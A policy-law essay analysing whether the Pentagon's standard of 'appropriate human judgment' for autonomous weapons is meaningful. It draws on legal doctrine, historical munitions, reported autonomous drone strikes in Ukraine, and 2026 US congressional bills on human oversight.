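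A lawmaker who dislikes this can write a rule instead of a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers set a rule's content in advance, for example by banning speeds above 55 miles per hour. A standard gets most of its content afterward, when someone decides whether a driver's speed was excessive. Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must study the possible cases beforehand, but they are easier to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be worth the extra work when similar conduct happens often, and that standards tend to be better when cases are rare and varied.

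Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asked Congress for a rule requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Anyone with the weapon's log could check compliance. But an operator could comply by looking at a blank screen for five seconds, and would break the rule by taking two seconds to confirm that a fast-moving radar track was an incoming missile, even if the decision required nothing more. The group anticipated some of these problems, so its proposal would let commanders waive the minimum and would exclude time-critical defence. These exceptions restore much of the discretion that a fixed minimum removes.

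A standard probably suits the present situation under Kaplow's test. The Pentagon is unlikely to be reviewing many unsupervised weapons, and an underwater drone that hunts submarines has little in common with a quadcopter over a town. The case for rules will get stronger as militaries buy similar drones by the thousand. Kaplow's account also shows that a standard works only if someone applies it to real cases and the people it binds can learn the results.

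### Why the courts would not void the phrase

The doctrine that lets American courts strike down vague laws is of little use here, because it comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process and mainly protects people whom the government might punish. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a penal law fails if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". People need fair warning of what could send them to prison, and a law with no clear limits lets police and prosecutors decide what to punish. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court used the doctrine to strike down a clause that lengthened sentences for offenders whose earlier crimes had involved a "serious potential risk" of injury.

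The directive's central provision carries no prison term. It restrains a government department, which has no due process right against its own policy. A loose reading most endangers the people the weapon might kill by mistake, but the vagueness doctrine does not protect them because they are not the ones who must obey the phrase.

A soldier charged with violating the directive could raise the vagueness doctrine, but he would have to overcome *Parker v. Levy* (1974). Howard Levy, an Army doctor who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam, argued that the offence of "conduct unbecoming an officer and a gentleman" was too vague to support his conviction. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress may define military offences more broadly than civilian ones and noting that military courts and long custom had already narrowed the phrase's meaning.

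### Values and the reasonableness tests

"Appropriate" is an evaluative word. A reviewer who worries most about losing a war over Taiwan will accept less human involvement than one who worries most about mistakenly striking a bus of refugees. But lawyers have worked for centuries with equally evaluative terms, the most familiar of which is "reasonable care."

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hay ignited and the cottages burned. His lawyers relied on the subjective test that critics fear, arguing that he had honestly followed his own best judgment. The court rejected that test because judgment varies from person to person, like the length of a foot, and asked instead what a man of ordinary prudence would have done.

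Courts have also refused to let an industry set its own test. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a gale off the American east coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that courts must ultimately decide what prudence requires.

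A closer comparison is the law of armed conflict, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the anticipated military advantage. No common unit exists for weighing a bridge against the people living beside it, so courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian harm and military advantage differently, and that commanders from different military traditions would not always agree either. But the committee thought they would agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. Three years later the tribunal applied a version of the test when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose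 forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

An evaluative word can constrain people who disagree about values, partly because they can identify the purpose it serves. Hart discussed laws that require a company to charge a "fair rate". Those words don't determine a single correct price, but they rule out a price so high that it exploits the public or so low that nobody would run the service, because either would defeat any reason for regulating prices. Similarly, the appropriate dose of an anaesthetic varies from patient to patient, but doctors don't conclude that any dose will do.

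American officials have said that the purpose of human judgment is to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This purpose gives the phrase "appropriate human judgment" some meaning that does not depend on the reviewer's politics. If a commander cannot foresee what kinds of things a weapon will attack, the weapon cannot reliably carry out that commander's intentions, and the level of judgment is too low. The purpose gives less guidance on how much risk of error is acceptable, so reviewers' values will affect their decisions on that question.

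The other part of the reason is institutional. Reasonable care would be a fairly empty phrase if courts had never applied it. Three things have given it content, and the Pentagon's phrase has much less of each:

| | Reasonable care | Reasonable commander | Appropriate human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Many thousands of published decisions | A small number of war crimes judgments | No published decisions on particular weapons |
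| Shared practice | Trade customs, which courts may reject | Manuals, training and military legal advice | Long experience with defensive systems, little with unsupervised ones |
| Outside judge | Civil courts and juries | Courts-martial and tribunals, but seldom | None under the directive |

The middle column suggests that a standard can survive with few precedents and little judicial review if the people who apply it share a body of training. That is encouraging for the Pentagon's phrase, because the same officers and lawyers would apply it. Decades of operating Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx have also given them some shared sense of when a machine should fire on its own. Still, at least one insider thinks this experience is not enough. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College Press, urged the department to define clearly what appropriate human judgment means throughout an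 engagement, and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after the weapon is activated.

Congress could supply the missing content, but its attempts so far have been mixed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels. A weapon belongs to Level 1 if its failure would pose "little to no risk to human life or safety", and to Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The levels describe danger, and the definition does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either one. The sponsors' summary instead explains the phrase in terms of operators who can monitor the system (Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026)).

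U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, replaces the phrase with a longer list of abilities that commanders and operators must have. However, several of its duties apply only "when appropriate given system design", so they still depend on the disputed word. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June draws on both proposals. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's bill would also require records of how a system selected its targets, which would at least give a later judge something to examine.

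### How the Supreme Court reads "appropriate"

The word "appropriate" has a history in American administrative law that would matter if Congress put "appropriate human judgment" into a statute. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided to regulate without considering cost at that stage. It estimated annual costs of $9.6 billion and directly measurable benefits of $4 million to $6 million from cutting the toxic pollutants, although it also expected tens of billions of dollars in side benefits from cleaner air.

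The agency lost five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia called "appropriate" a "broad and all-encompassing term" and reasoned that, because it covers all the relevant factors, an official applying it cannot ignore one as important as cost. Even the four dissenters agreed that the agency had to consider cost at some point, but they argued that it had done so later in the process.

The decision is good evidence against the claim that "appropriate" forbids nothing. By analogy, a Pentagon official who approved a weapon without asking how long an operator would have to decide, or which civilians might be nearby, would have ignored an important part of the problem. But the Court did not tell the agency how to weigh cost. In 2016 the agency considered cost and again found regulation appropriate. It reversed that finding in 2020, under Trump, and restored it in 2023, under President Joe Biden, though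 the statute had not changed. Officials had to consider cost because of the word "appropriate", but their conclusions still followed the politics of the administration, much as the evaluative charge predicts.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) supports reading "appropriate" as giving an agency more discretion. The Court overturned a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. But it recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a decision to an agency, and it gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that allow agencies flexibility. In those cases a court identifies the limits of the delegated power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

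A statute requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" would therefore probably let the Pentagon choose the level, within limits. Judges could rule that some arrangements fall outside the statute's wording and demand reasons for the rest. They could do so only if a case reached court. Companies that must pay for pollution controls can sue, but it is hard to identify who could sue over a weapon's design. The main statute on judicial review of agencies also exempts "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". The House sponsors' "clear legal requirement" would bind the Pentagon, but mostly by requiring it to consider the right factors.

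### The case for deliberate vagueness

Supporters of the phrase argue that it is vague for good reasons, the first of which is that technology changes quickly. Horowitz has defended the 2023 text as adaptable, and Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy in this area may be outdated in six months. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI have a similar concern about writing the directive into statute. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules, it could let them expire after a year or two so that it has to revisit them.

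Vague words also help governments agree. Crootof pointed out that states often accept a broad principle first, such as the right to life, and argue later over what it covers. Two of the oldest limits on weapons, the bans on those that are indiscriminate by nature and those that cause unnecessary suffering, clearly exclude some weapons and leave room for honest disagreement about others. Crootof was defending "meaningful human control", which several governments had dismissed in Geneva as "too vague, subjective and unclear", so the objection to the American phrase also applies to its main rival. More precise definitions often just lead to arguments about different words. Crootof observed that if a definition requires "informed" decisions and "sufficient" information, states will dispute those terms instead.

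This defence is stronger in Geneva than in Washington. The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report on 4 September 2026 after three years of sessions, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks whether this was "consensus without agreement". Dozens of governments with opposed interests may have no other way to agree on a text. The Pentagon had no such excuse for the directive, since it was writing rules for itself. Congress is in between, because the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted most of the Coons–Reed language, and a stricter phrase might well have lost some of that support.

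In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company, make the most practical case for flexibility. They imagine a commander who authorises a weapon to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour in a defined area, with set confidence thresholds and abort procedures. They argue that requiring another person to click "approve" at the last second might add nothing if that person has been awake for 18 hours and has no time to check. They also point out that the House bill exempts missile defence, an acknowledgement that the right amount of human involvement depends on the mission.

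Their argument for variation is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the standard must stay undefined. Wesley and Poynton list what commanders should settle, including the class of target, the limits of time and place, and the point at which the weapon must abort. They would require more direct human review in populated areas or where the targets are people, and would prohibit systems whose actions nobody can predict or audit. A policy could state all of that and still let what counts as appropriate differ between a ship's defences and a drone over a city. Article 36 also accepts flexibility for future technology, but only alongside a legal obligation to keep human control and a ban on systems without it (Article 36's *Evaluating human control*).

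Critics of deliberate vagueness usually reply that it favours whoever deploys the weapon. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, said of the unspecified oversight in Trump's June memorandum that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems" (Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026)). The history of landmines supports him. Campaigners argued that antipersonnel mines were already illegal because they are indiscriminate, and the United States answered that its self-deactivating "smart" mines were not. The vague principle could not settle the dispute. Most countries ended it for themselves by joining a 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines outright, which the United States never signed.

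Vagueness can also make officials more careful, because people who are unsure where a limit lies may stay well away from it. The Pentagon's stated practice of always keeping a human in the loop may be an example. But officials can relax this caution whenever they choose, because the text does not require it.

### The Pentagon as its own judge

The wording of "appropriate human judgment" does not make the standard self-judging. Laws sometimes refer explicitly to the decision-maker's own opinion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court examined a statute that let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it advisable. It held that those words left judges no standard for reviewing the decision, though they could still hear constitutional claims. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered a treaty that excused measures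 "necessary" to protect a country's essential security interests. Because the treaty did not refer to measures the country itself considered necessary, the judges decided the question themselves and ruled against the United States.

The directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, not levels that the Secretary of Defense deems appropriate. An official who approves a weapon can therefore be wrong about whether it meets the standard, even if nobody overrules the approval. In Hart's example of a game, the scorer's ruling may be final and still be wrong, because the rules determine the right score. The score would be whatever the scorer said only in a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

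In practice, though, "appropriate" comes close to meaning whatever the Pentagon says it means, because outsiders rarely see how the term is applied. The department does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, so nobody outside can compare one approval with another or argue that a new weapon needs more human involvement than the last. The review has some internal separation, since the senior officials who approve a weapon are not the engineers who built it, and Horowitz has a point when he says that the military wants weapons it can rely on. But an interest in reliability is not quite an interest in human judgment, because a commander has much less reason to reject a drone that usually hits the right truck without anyone having thought about it than one that hits the wrong truck.

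The word "appropriate" is vague and evaluative, but so is "reasonable care", which still works as a standard. The Pentagon's phrase differs because an interested party applies it in private, so it never acquires the precedents that would narrow the vagueness and limit the influence of the reviewer's values. Of the three charges, only this last one holds up, and it supports a weaker conclusion than critics usually draw. The phrase does rule some things out, but beyond the obvious cases nobody outside the department can tell which.

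Replacing "appropriate" with another adjective would not remove the subjectivity. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Congress for "meaningful" oversight by an operator with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Their demand for a human decision on each target is much stricter than the directive, but someone would still have to decide what is meaningful, enough and genuine. A numerical rule would work better because the weapon's records would show a breach, though only to someone allowed to read them. The Coons–Reed bill would prevent a Deputy Secretary from changing the "appropriate" standard by signing a new directive, but officials in the same department would still verify compliance.

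## Whether appropriate oversight can be zero

Some weapons leave people nothing to do after launch. If the law requires an appropriate amount of oversight and a weapon permits none, even an official who reviews weapons in good faith and publishes every decision must either reject the weapon or conclude that the appropriate amount is zero.

### The dilemma in premises

The objection runs:

1. The law requires appropriate human oversight of an autonomous weapon, and an appropriate ability to intervene in its operation.
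2. Some autonomous weapons allow neither after activation.
3. Such a weapon is therefore either unlawful, or lawful because the appropriate amount is zero.
4. If zero can be appropriate, a weapon that allows no human involvement can satisfy the law.
5. A duty that such a weapon can satisfy excludes nothing.

Both options in premise 3 have a drawback. If these weapons are unlawful, the law bans a class of weapons that could still be approved under American policy, and perhaps some munitions that have been in service for decades. If they are lawful, a military can apparently meet the duty by doing nothing.

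This objection applies only partly to Directive 3000.09, because the directive's central sentence concerns judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. The objection is stronger against language about oversight and intervention, which appears in the directive's "Governable" principle and more often in the 2026 proposals. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), for example, presents the House bill as a barrier to intentionally lethal strikes "without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop".

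"Appropriate oversight" presupposes some oversight, whereas "appropriate levels of oversight" could include none, just as the appropriate amount of salt in a recipe could be zero. The directive uses "levels", but it also uses the verb "exercise", and exercising judgment means using some. Its wording therefore probably excludes zero judgment overall, though it doesn't specify when the judgment has to happen.

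### A simple formula

Let *h* be the human involvement a weapon allows, and let *a*(*c*) be the amount that is appropriate in context *c*, meaning the mission, the place, the time available and the people nearby. The weapon complies in that context when

*h* ≥ *a*(*c*)

Nobody can measure either quantity in real units, so the formula only clarifies the logic. A weapon with *h* = 0 complies only where *a*(*c*) = 0. For the duty to exclude nothing, *a*(*c*) would have to be 0 in every context, but premise 4 establishes only that it is 0 in at least one. A drone that nobody can stop might comply over an empty stretch of ocean but not over a town, so premise 5 doesn't follow.

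The objection can be repaired, though. Suppose a reviewer reasons that a drone has no radio link, so supervising it is impossible, and therefore no supervision is appropriate. The reviewer has set *a* by looking at *h*, and a weapon judged this way can never fail the standard. The 2018 American working paper makes this mistake easy, because it lets the appropriate level vary with the weapon as well as the situation. Senator Kelly's bill comes even closer to the mistake by making several duties depend on the weapon's design.

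Some features of a weapon should help determine how much human involvement is appropriate. A large warhead or a long range makes a mistake more harmful, so it should raise the involvement required. The lack of a means of control should not count in this way, because the duty is meant to be a test of whether that lack is acceptable. A law can prevent this circular reasoning by stating that nobody may cite a weapon's lack of a control link as the reason it doesn't need one.

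### A duty that doing nothing can satisfy

Ordinary law contains many duties that people sometimes fulfil by doing nothing. In England, occupiers of land must take reasonable care to keep visitors safe, which can include warning them of dangers. In *Darby v National Trust* (2001), the widow of a man who drowned while swimming in a pond on the grounds of a country house argued that the Trust should have put up warning signs. The Court of Appeal held that reasonable care required no signs, because the risk of drowning in a pond is obvious to any adult.

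The duty to warn remained in force after the case. If the pond had contained an unusual hazard that swimmers could not see, the same duty might well have required a sign. A duty can coherently be conditional in this way, requiring action only when certain facts are present.

Zero oversight was enough at the pond because the swimmer could see the danger and stay out of the water. A family driving past a column of enemy trucks cannot see that a drone is searching the road, and could do little about it even if they knew. Zero oversight of a weapon therefore needs a different justification, either that no protected person is within reach or that something other than a supervisor keeps the weapon away from them.

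People bound by a conditional duty also need to know its conditions. Landowners can learn theirs from published judgments. The directive gives weapon designers some conditions, chiefly the limits on time and area, but it does not specify when a weapon may lack any means of intervention. The standard can therefore be criticized as incomplete, but not as incoherent.

### Before, during and after

Treating human involvement as a single quantity hides when it happens. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, set out six phases that governments had identified in Geneva, running from early research to the review of an attack's effects. Three are enough for the dilemma:

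- *h*₁, involvement before activation, such as choosing the kind of target, studying the area and setting the limits;
- *h*₂, involvement during operation, such as watching the weapon and calling it off;
- *h*₃, involvement after the attack, such as assessing the damage, investigating mistakes and changing the rules for the next launch.

An unsupervised system has *h*₂ = 0 by definition, but it can still have a great deal of *h*₁. The claim in premise 4 that an unsupervised weapon has no human involvement is therefore wrong.

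The disagreement is over whether the phases can compensate for each other. If a law requires only that *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ ≥ *a*(*c*), careful planning can make up for a complete lack of supervision. If it sets a separate minimum for each phase, planning cannot replace supervision where supervision is required.

Boulanin and colleagues take a position between these two. They write that human involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control at the point of use, because the people responsible must make judgments about a specific attack. An engineer who trained the software to recognise tanks two years ago does not know the village where it will be used tomorrow. Besides supervision, control at the point of use includes the limits a user places on targets, area and duration, and measures that keep civilians out of the area. On this view, a commander's preparation for a particular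 mission can count for a lot, but the manufacturer's testing cannot replace it.

Involvement after the attack (*h*₃) comes too late for anyone the weapon has hit, though it can protect the people near the next target. Unless another aircraft is watching, a military that gives up supervision (*h*₂) will often lose much of *h*₃ too, and almost everything will depend on the planning. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator log and no video. If it also blows itself up on the target, it destroys its own record too.

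### Torpedoes, missiles and mines

Weapons that nobody can recall are much older than the debate about them. According to the journal Nature, weapons that identify and attack targets automatically go back more than 80 years. One early example it gives is the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that used microphones to home in on German U-boats from 1943. Aircraft dropped it near a submarine that had just dived. The crew had no control over it after release, so *h*₂ was zero.

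Many later "fire-and-forget" missiles work the same way. American policy classifies them as semi-autonomous, but like an unsupervised drone, they cannot be stopped after launch. Anyone who thinks a weapon is unlawful because it cannot be recalled has to explain why navies and air forces have used such weapons for generations with little protest.

The likely explanation is that little time or distance separated the human decision from the explosion. Fido's users had just seen their target, so their planning was still current when the weapon struck. A fishing boat was unlikely to be mistaken for a submerged submarine in those few minutes.

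Mines are the better comparison for a drone that waits or searches. The person who lays a mine chooses a place and a type of trigger but not a particular victim, and the mine may go off years later. As early as 1907, the Eighth Hague Convention prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The same article prohibited torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing. It allowed both weapons to operate without human intervention but limited how long they could remain dangerous.

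Boulanin and colleagues note that militaries already restrict the use of sea mines and anti-vehicle mines with measures such as exclusion zones, barriers and warnings. Most countries banned antipersonnel mines because they decided that no such measures were enough.

The history therefore gives limited support to the claim that the world has always tolerated weapons that cannot be recalled. It shows that zero intervention can be acceptable for a few minutes against a target someone has just seen. As the delay grew, governments demanded more in return.

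### How much time a person has

Supporters of low human involvement usually begin with missile defence, where the time available is short and easy to calculate. A missile at distance *d* approaching at speed *v* arrives after *t* = *d*/*v*. The table uses illustrative figures for a fairly ordinary missile, flying a little below the speed of sound, and a fast one, flying at about two and a half times that speed.

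| Distance at which the crew sees the missile | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 1.5 km | 5 seconds | under 2 seconds |

A trained crew has time to make a decision when a missile is 25 kilometres away, but not to discuss it, and has almost no time at 1.5 kilometres. The number of missiles matters as well as their speed. Suppose eight missiles travelling at 850 metres per second appear together at 25 kilometres, and the ship must fire on all of them before they come within 1.5 kilometres. The crew has about 28 seconds (23,500 ÷ 850), or three and a half seconds per missile if one person has to approve every shot.

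Three and a half seconds is shorter than the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed. ARI argues that below that minimum, human judgment becomes "presumptively unreliable" in many operational contexts. This is a good reason not to rely on a person's approval in the last moments of a missile attack, and ARI's proposal accordingly exempts defence against such attacks.

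American air defence has moved towards automation since the late 1950s, for this reason and others. The SAGE network, which controlled the air defences of the continental United States, at first highlighted available defences to operators, who gave the order to engage. According to CNAS (2021), the military eventually deployed weapons that could perform every function of an engagement autonomously.

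Even so, missile defence is a poor example of zero oversight. Nobody approves each individual shot, but *h*₂ remains above zero because the crew decides when to switch the system into automatic mode, can switch it off again, and watches the radar.

A drone might spend 40 minutes searching for vehicles while enemy jamming blocks its radio. That is long enough for 480 of the group's five-second decisions, but a supervisor couldn't intervene because no signal can reach the drone. The argument from speed, which justifies automatic fire against missiles, doesn't apply to this weapon during its search. The weapon's supporters need a separate argument about jamming.

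The long search also makes the commander's planning less reliable. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about half a kilometre in the 29 seconds before a fast missile arrives, but 40 kilometres during a 40-minute search. A commander who checked the roads before launch would have to know about nearly every vehicle within 40 kilometres of the search area to be sure which ones might be inside it by the end. Planning is therefore least able to replace a supervisor on long searches like this one, which the drone carries out without a supervisor.

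The argument about jamming is still serious, because an enemy could defeat a whole fleet with transmitters if every drone had to abandon its mission when it lost its link. Boulanin and colleagues accept that an opponent may make supervision impossible, but unlike many supporters of autonomy, they conclude that users have more need of other restrictions where jamming is likely, such as a narrower range of targets and a fail-safe. For instance, a drone that lost its link might be allowed to continue only against air-defence radars, and otherwise have to turn back or destroy itself. That would preserve only some of its military value.

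### The attacks in Ukraine

Two attacks that became public in 2026 suggest that militaries have already used drones in this way.

The earlier one reportedly took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. A Ukrainian unit sent out ten drones, which cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and struck Russian soldiers without human involvement in the final decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports at least two deaths. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets on their own. A manufacturer also benefits from a reputation for advanced technology,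 so the claim deserves some caution.

If it is accurate, choosing the area was the only human decision about who would die there. That choice might have been enough to protect civilians, if the unit had good reason to think none were there. It could not protect a Russian soldier who was lying wounded or trying to surrender. Because a person can stop being a lawful target at any moment, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people are likely to need human supervision or direct control in all circumstances.

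In the second attack, on 6 July 2026, Russian drones struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe that the drone responsible was fully autonomous. Drones of this type carried cameras but no antennas, and the one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones, with stored images of the terrain for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise.

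*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths are the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it would pick out a final target, such as propane tanks, by itself. The evidence is considerably better than for the Ukrainian test, though most of it comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Reporters saw the modules inside two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

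The software does not seem to have chosen the wrong target. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel. A pilot with a video link might have cleared the wall or broken off the attack, but might also have flown on and hit the propane tanks, with even worse results.

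The most important decision, to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, came before launch. A rule that counts planning as human involvement has to judge the quality of the planning. Otherwise, Russia's decision would satisfy it. Boulanin and colleagues warn against target profiles that cover objects civilians also use, unless the users have reliably excluded all such civilian objects from the area. A target profile that covers propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia clearly fails that test. A conditional duty would therefore prohibit the attack without banning unsupervised weapons in general.

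No duty of oversight would protect civilians from a government that wants to hit them, since its supervisors would let the attack go ahead. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) calls deliberate use against civilians the gravest danger of these weapons, and holds that the weapons themselves are not necessarily unlawful. Requirements for human involvement are meant instead to prevent mistakes by well-meaning militaries.

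Zaporizhzhia also shows how little human involvement may remain after an attack. Ukrainian investigators could reconstruct what happened partly because the drone's computer was not encrypted and some other drones had failed to explode. Nothing suggests that the operators who launched the drone learned as much. More cases may follow, as Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea of AI that selects targets.

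### Four ways out

The simplest way to resolve the dilemma is to count judgment exercised before launch. This is close to the official American reading and relies on the wider loop of planning decisions. In Small Wars Journal, Wesley and Poynton describe a commander who sets the mission's limits in advance. That commander has been heavily involved even if *h*₂ is zero. Under this approach, unsupervised weapons remain lawful, but the duty still rules out careless launches.

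This solution endangers people who enter the area after the planning has finished. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for a group of academics who want limits on military robots, call the Dutch version of the approach "deeply problematic", especially around civilians, because it allows the weapon unrestrained autonomy after deployment. The solution also weakens accountability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only what its users did before launch can count towards their liability, and they chose "a target category, not a victim". This worry is weaker when the launch itself was reckless, as it seems to have been in Zaporizhzhia, because the users can then be blamed for the decision to launch. It is strongest when a commander planned sensibly and the machine did something nobody could have foreseen.

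Another possibility is to set a floor in every phase, so that planning can never fully replace supervision. This fails as a compromise in the middle phase, where a floor above zero for *h*₂ would ban every unsupervised weapon and a floor of zero would add nothing to a requirement for good planning.

A minimum level of oversight is a separate option only if it applies to a weapon's design rather than its use in combat. Designers would have to give every weapon a working communications link and a stop command, but the rule would not be broken if an enemy blocked them. This would prohibit the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had no antenna, but allow a drone that had lost its signal. The link adds weight and expense, and its transmissions can help an enemy find the drone. The rule would also need to specify what a drone may do after losing its signal, because otherwise a military could install a link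 that it expects to fail.

A different problem with numerical floors is that one figure rarely suits every weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants its five-second floor to make semi-autonomous operation the default and fully autonomous engagement "a mission-tailored exception". Amoroso and Tamburrini object to any uniform level of control because milder forms may be enough for some defensive systems and for weapons in very limited environments.

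Lawmakers could instead ban weapons that don't allow human intervention. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) favors human supervision throughout a weapon's operation and the ability to intervene. The advantage of such a ban is that nobody has to estimate *a*(*c*). An inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop command without judging how much oversight its use in a particular valley requires.

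The ban would be both too broad and too narrow. Read literally, it would outlaw Fido and its successors, so its drafters would have to exclude weapons that strike a target an operator has just selected. It would also rule out some uses that endanger few civilians, such as hunting submarines far from shipping lanes, because radio signals barely penetrate water. Yet it would allow a weapon that had a stop button but no useful display. A military that obeyed the ban could also lose its drones to jamming while its enemy's drones kept flying.

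The last option is to require a means of intervention in general but **name exceptions**, the situations in which a weapon may do without one. The House bill, for example, exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The main benefit is that this shifts the burden of proof. An official who wants to approve a weapon with *h*₂ = 0 has to point to an exception that covers it, and can no longer just declare that no means of intervention was appropriate.

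Lists of exemptions go out of date, and each military service will want the weapons it favours included. Lists can also use the wrong categories. An exemption for missile defence, for example, covers both a missile that leaves two seconds to respond and a slow one that a crew sees at 25 kilometres, which leaves 83 seconds, enough for a human veto. Exceptions would work better if they described conditions, such as too little time for a person to act or an area that civilians cannot reach before the weapon expires, although such conditions are harder to verify than the name of a mission.

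Named exceptions are nevertheless the best of the four options, provided that the law also sets standards for the planning. They address the dilemma directly, because anyone who wants zero oversight has to justify it from a list written in advance. A narrow exception might follow Boulanin and colleagues, who think live supervision may be unnecessary for some weapons that attack only equipment, where control over the surroundings and tight limits on the weapon give the user enough certainty that no protected person is at risk. A torpedo hunting submarines in a closed military zone could qualify. The drones near Chasiv Yar could not, because they attacked people, and neither could the one in Zaporizhzhia, because civilians were all around its target. The military disadvantage would be greatest in contested towns where jamming is heavy and civilians remain. An American force bound by these conditions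 could not send an unsupervised drone to search such a town, even if its enemy did.

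## How the American bills of 2026 handle weapons that cannot be stopped

Members of Congress introduced at least six bills in 2026 that would set statutory limits on autonomous weapons. They are easiest to compare by applying each to the same weapon. Suppose the Army wants a small one-way drone that searches a set area for armoured vehicles for up to 40 minutes and dives on the first one it recognises. It has no radio receiver, because the Army expects the enemy to jam any signal. The commander chooses the area, the type of target and the time limit before launch, and a timer destroys the drone if it finds nothing. After launch nobody can watch it, redirect it or call it off. The vehicles have crews, so an attack would be lethal. Under Directive 3000.09 the Army could field this drone if the senior reviewers approved it.

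### The duty to intervene in the Coons–Reed bill

The bill by U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed opens with a policy requiring the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". To provide that oversight, personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use. Human operators must also "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

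The drone does not satisfy the duties to monitor and to intervene. Its timer is not a means for human intervention, because someone sets it before launch. The Pentagon's lawyers might argue that the Army can intervene at the level of the fleet, by grounding the other drones if one hits a bus. The words "deployed systems" could be read that way. But the bill gives "human operators" the power to intervene, and operators don't usually decide to withdraw a weapon from service.

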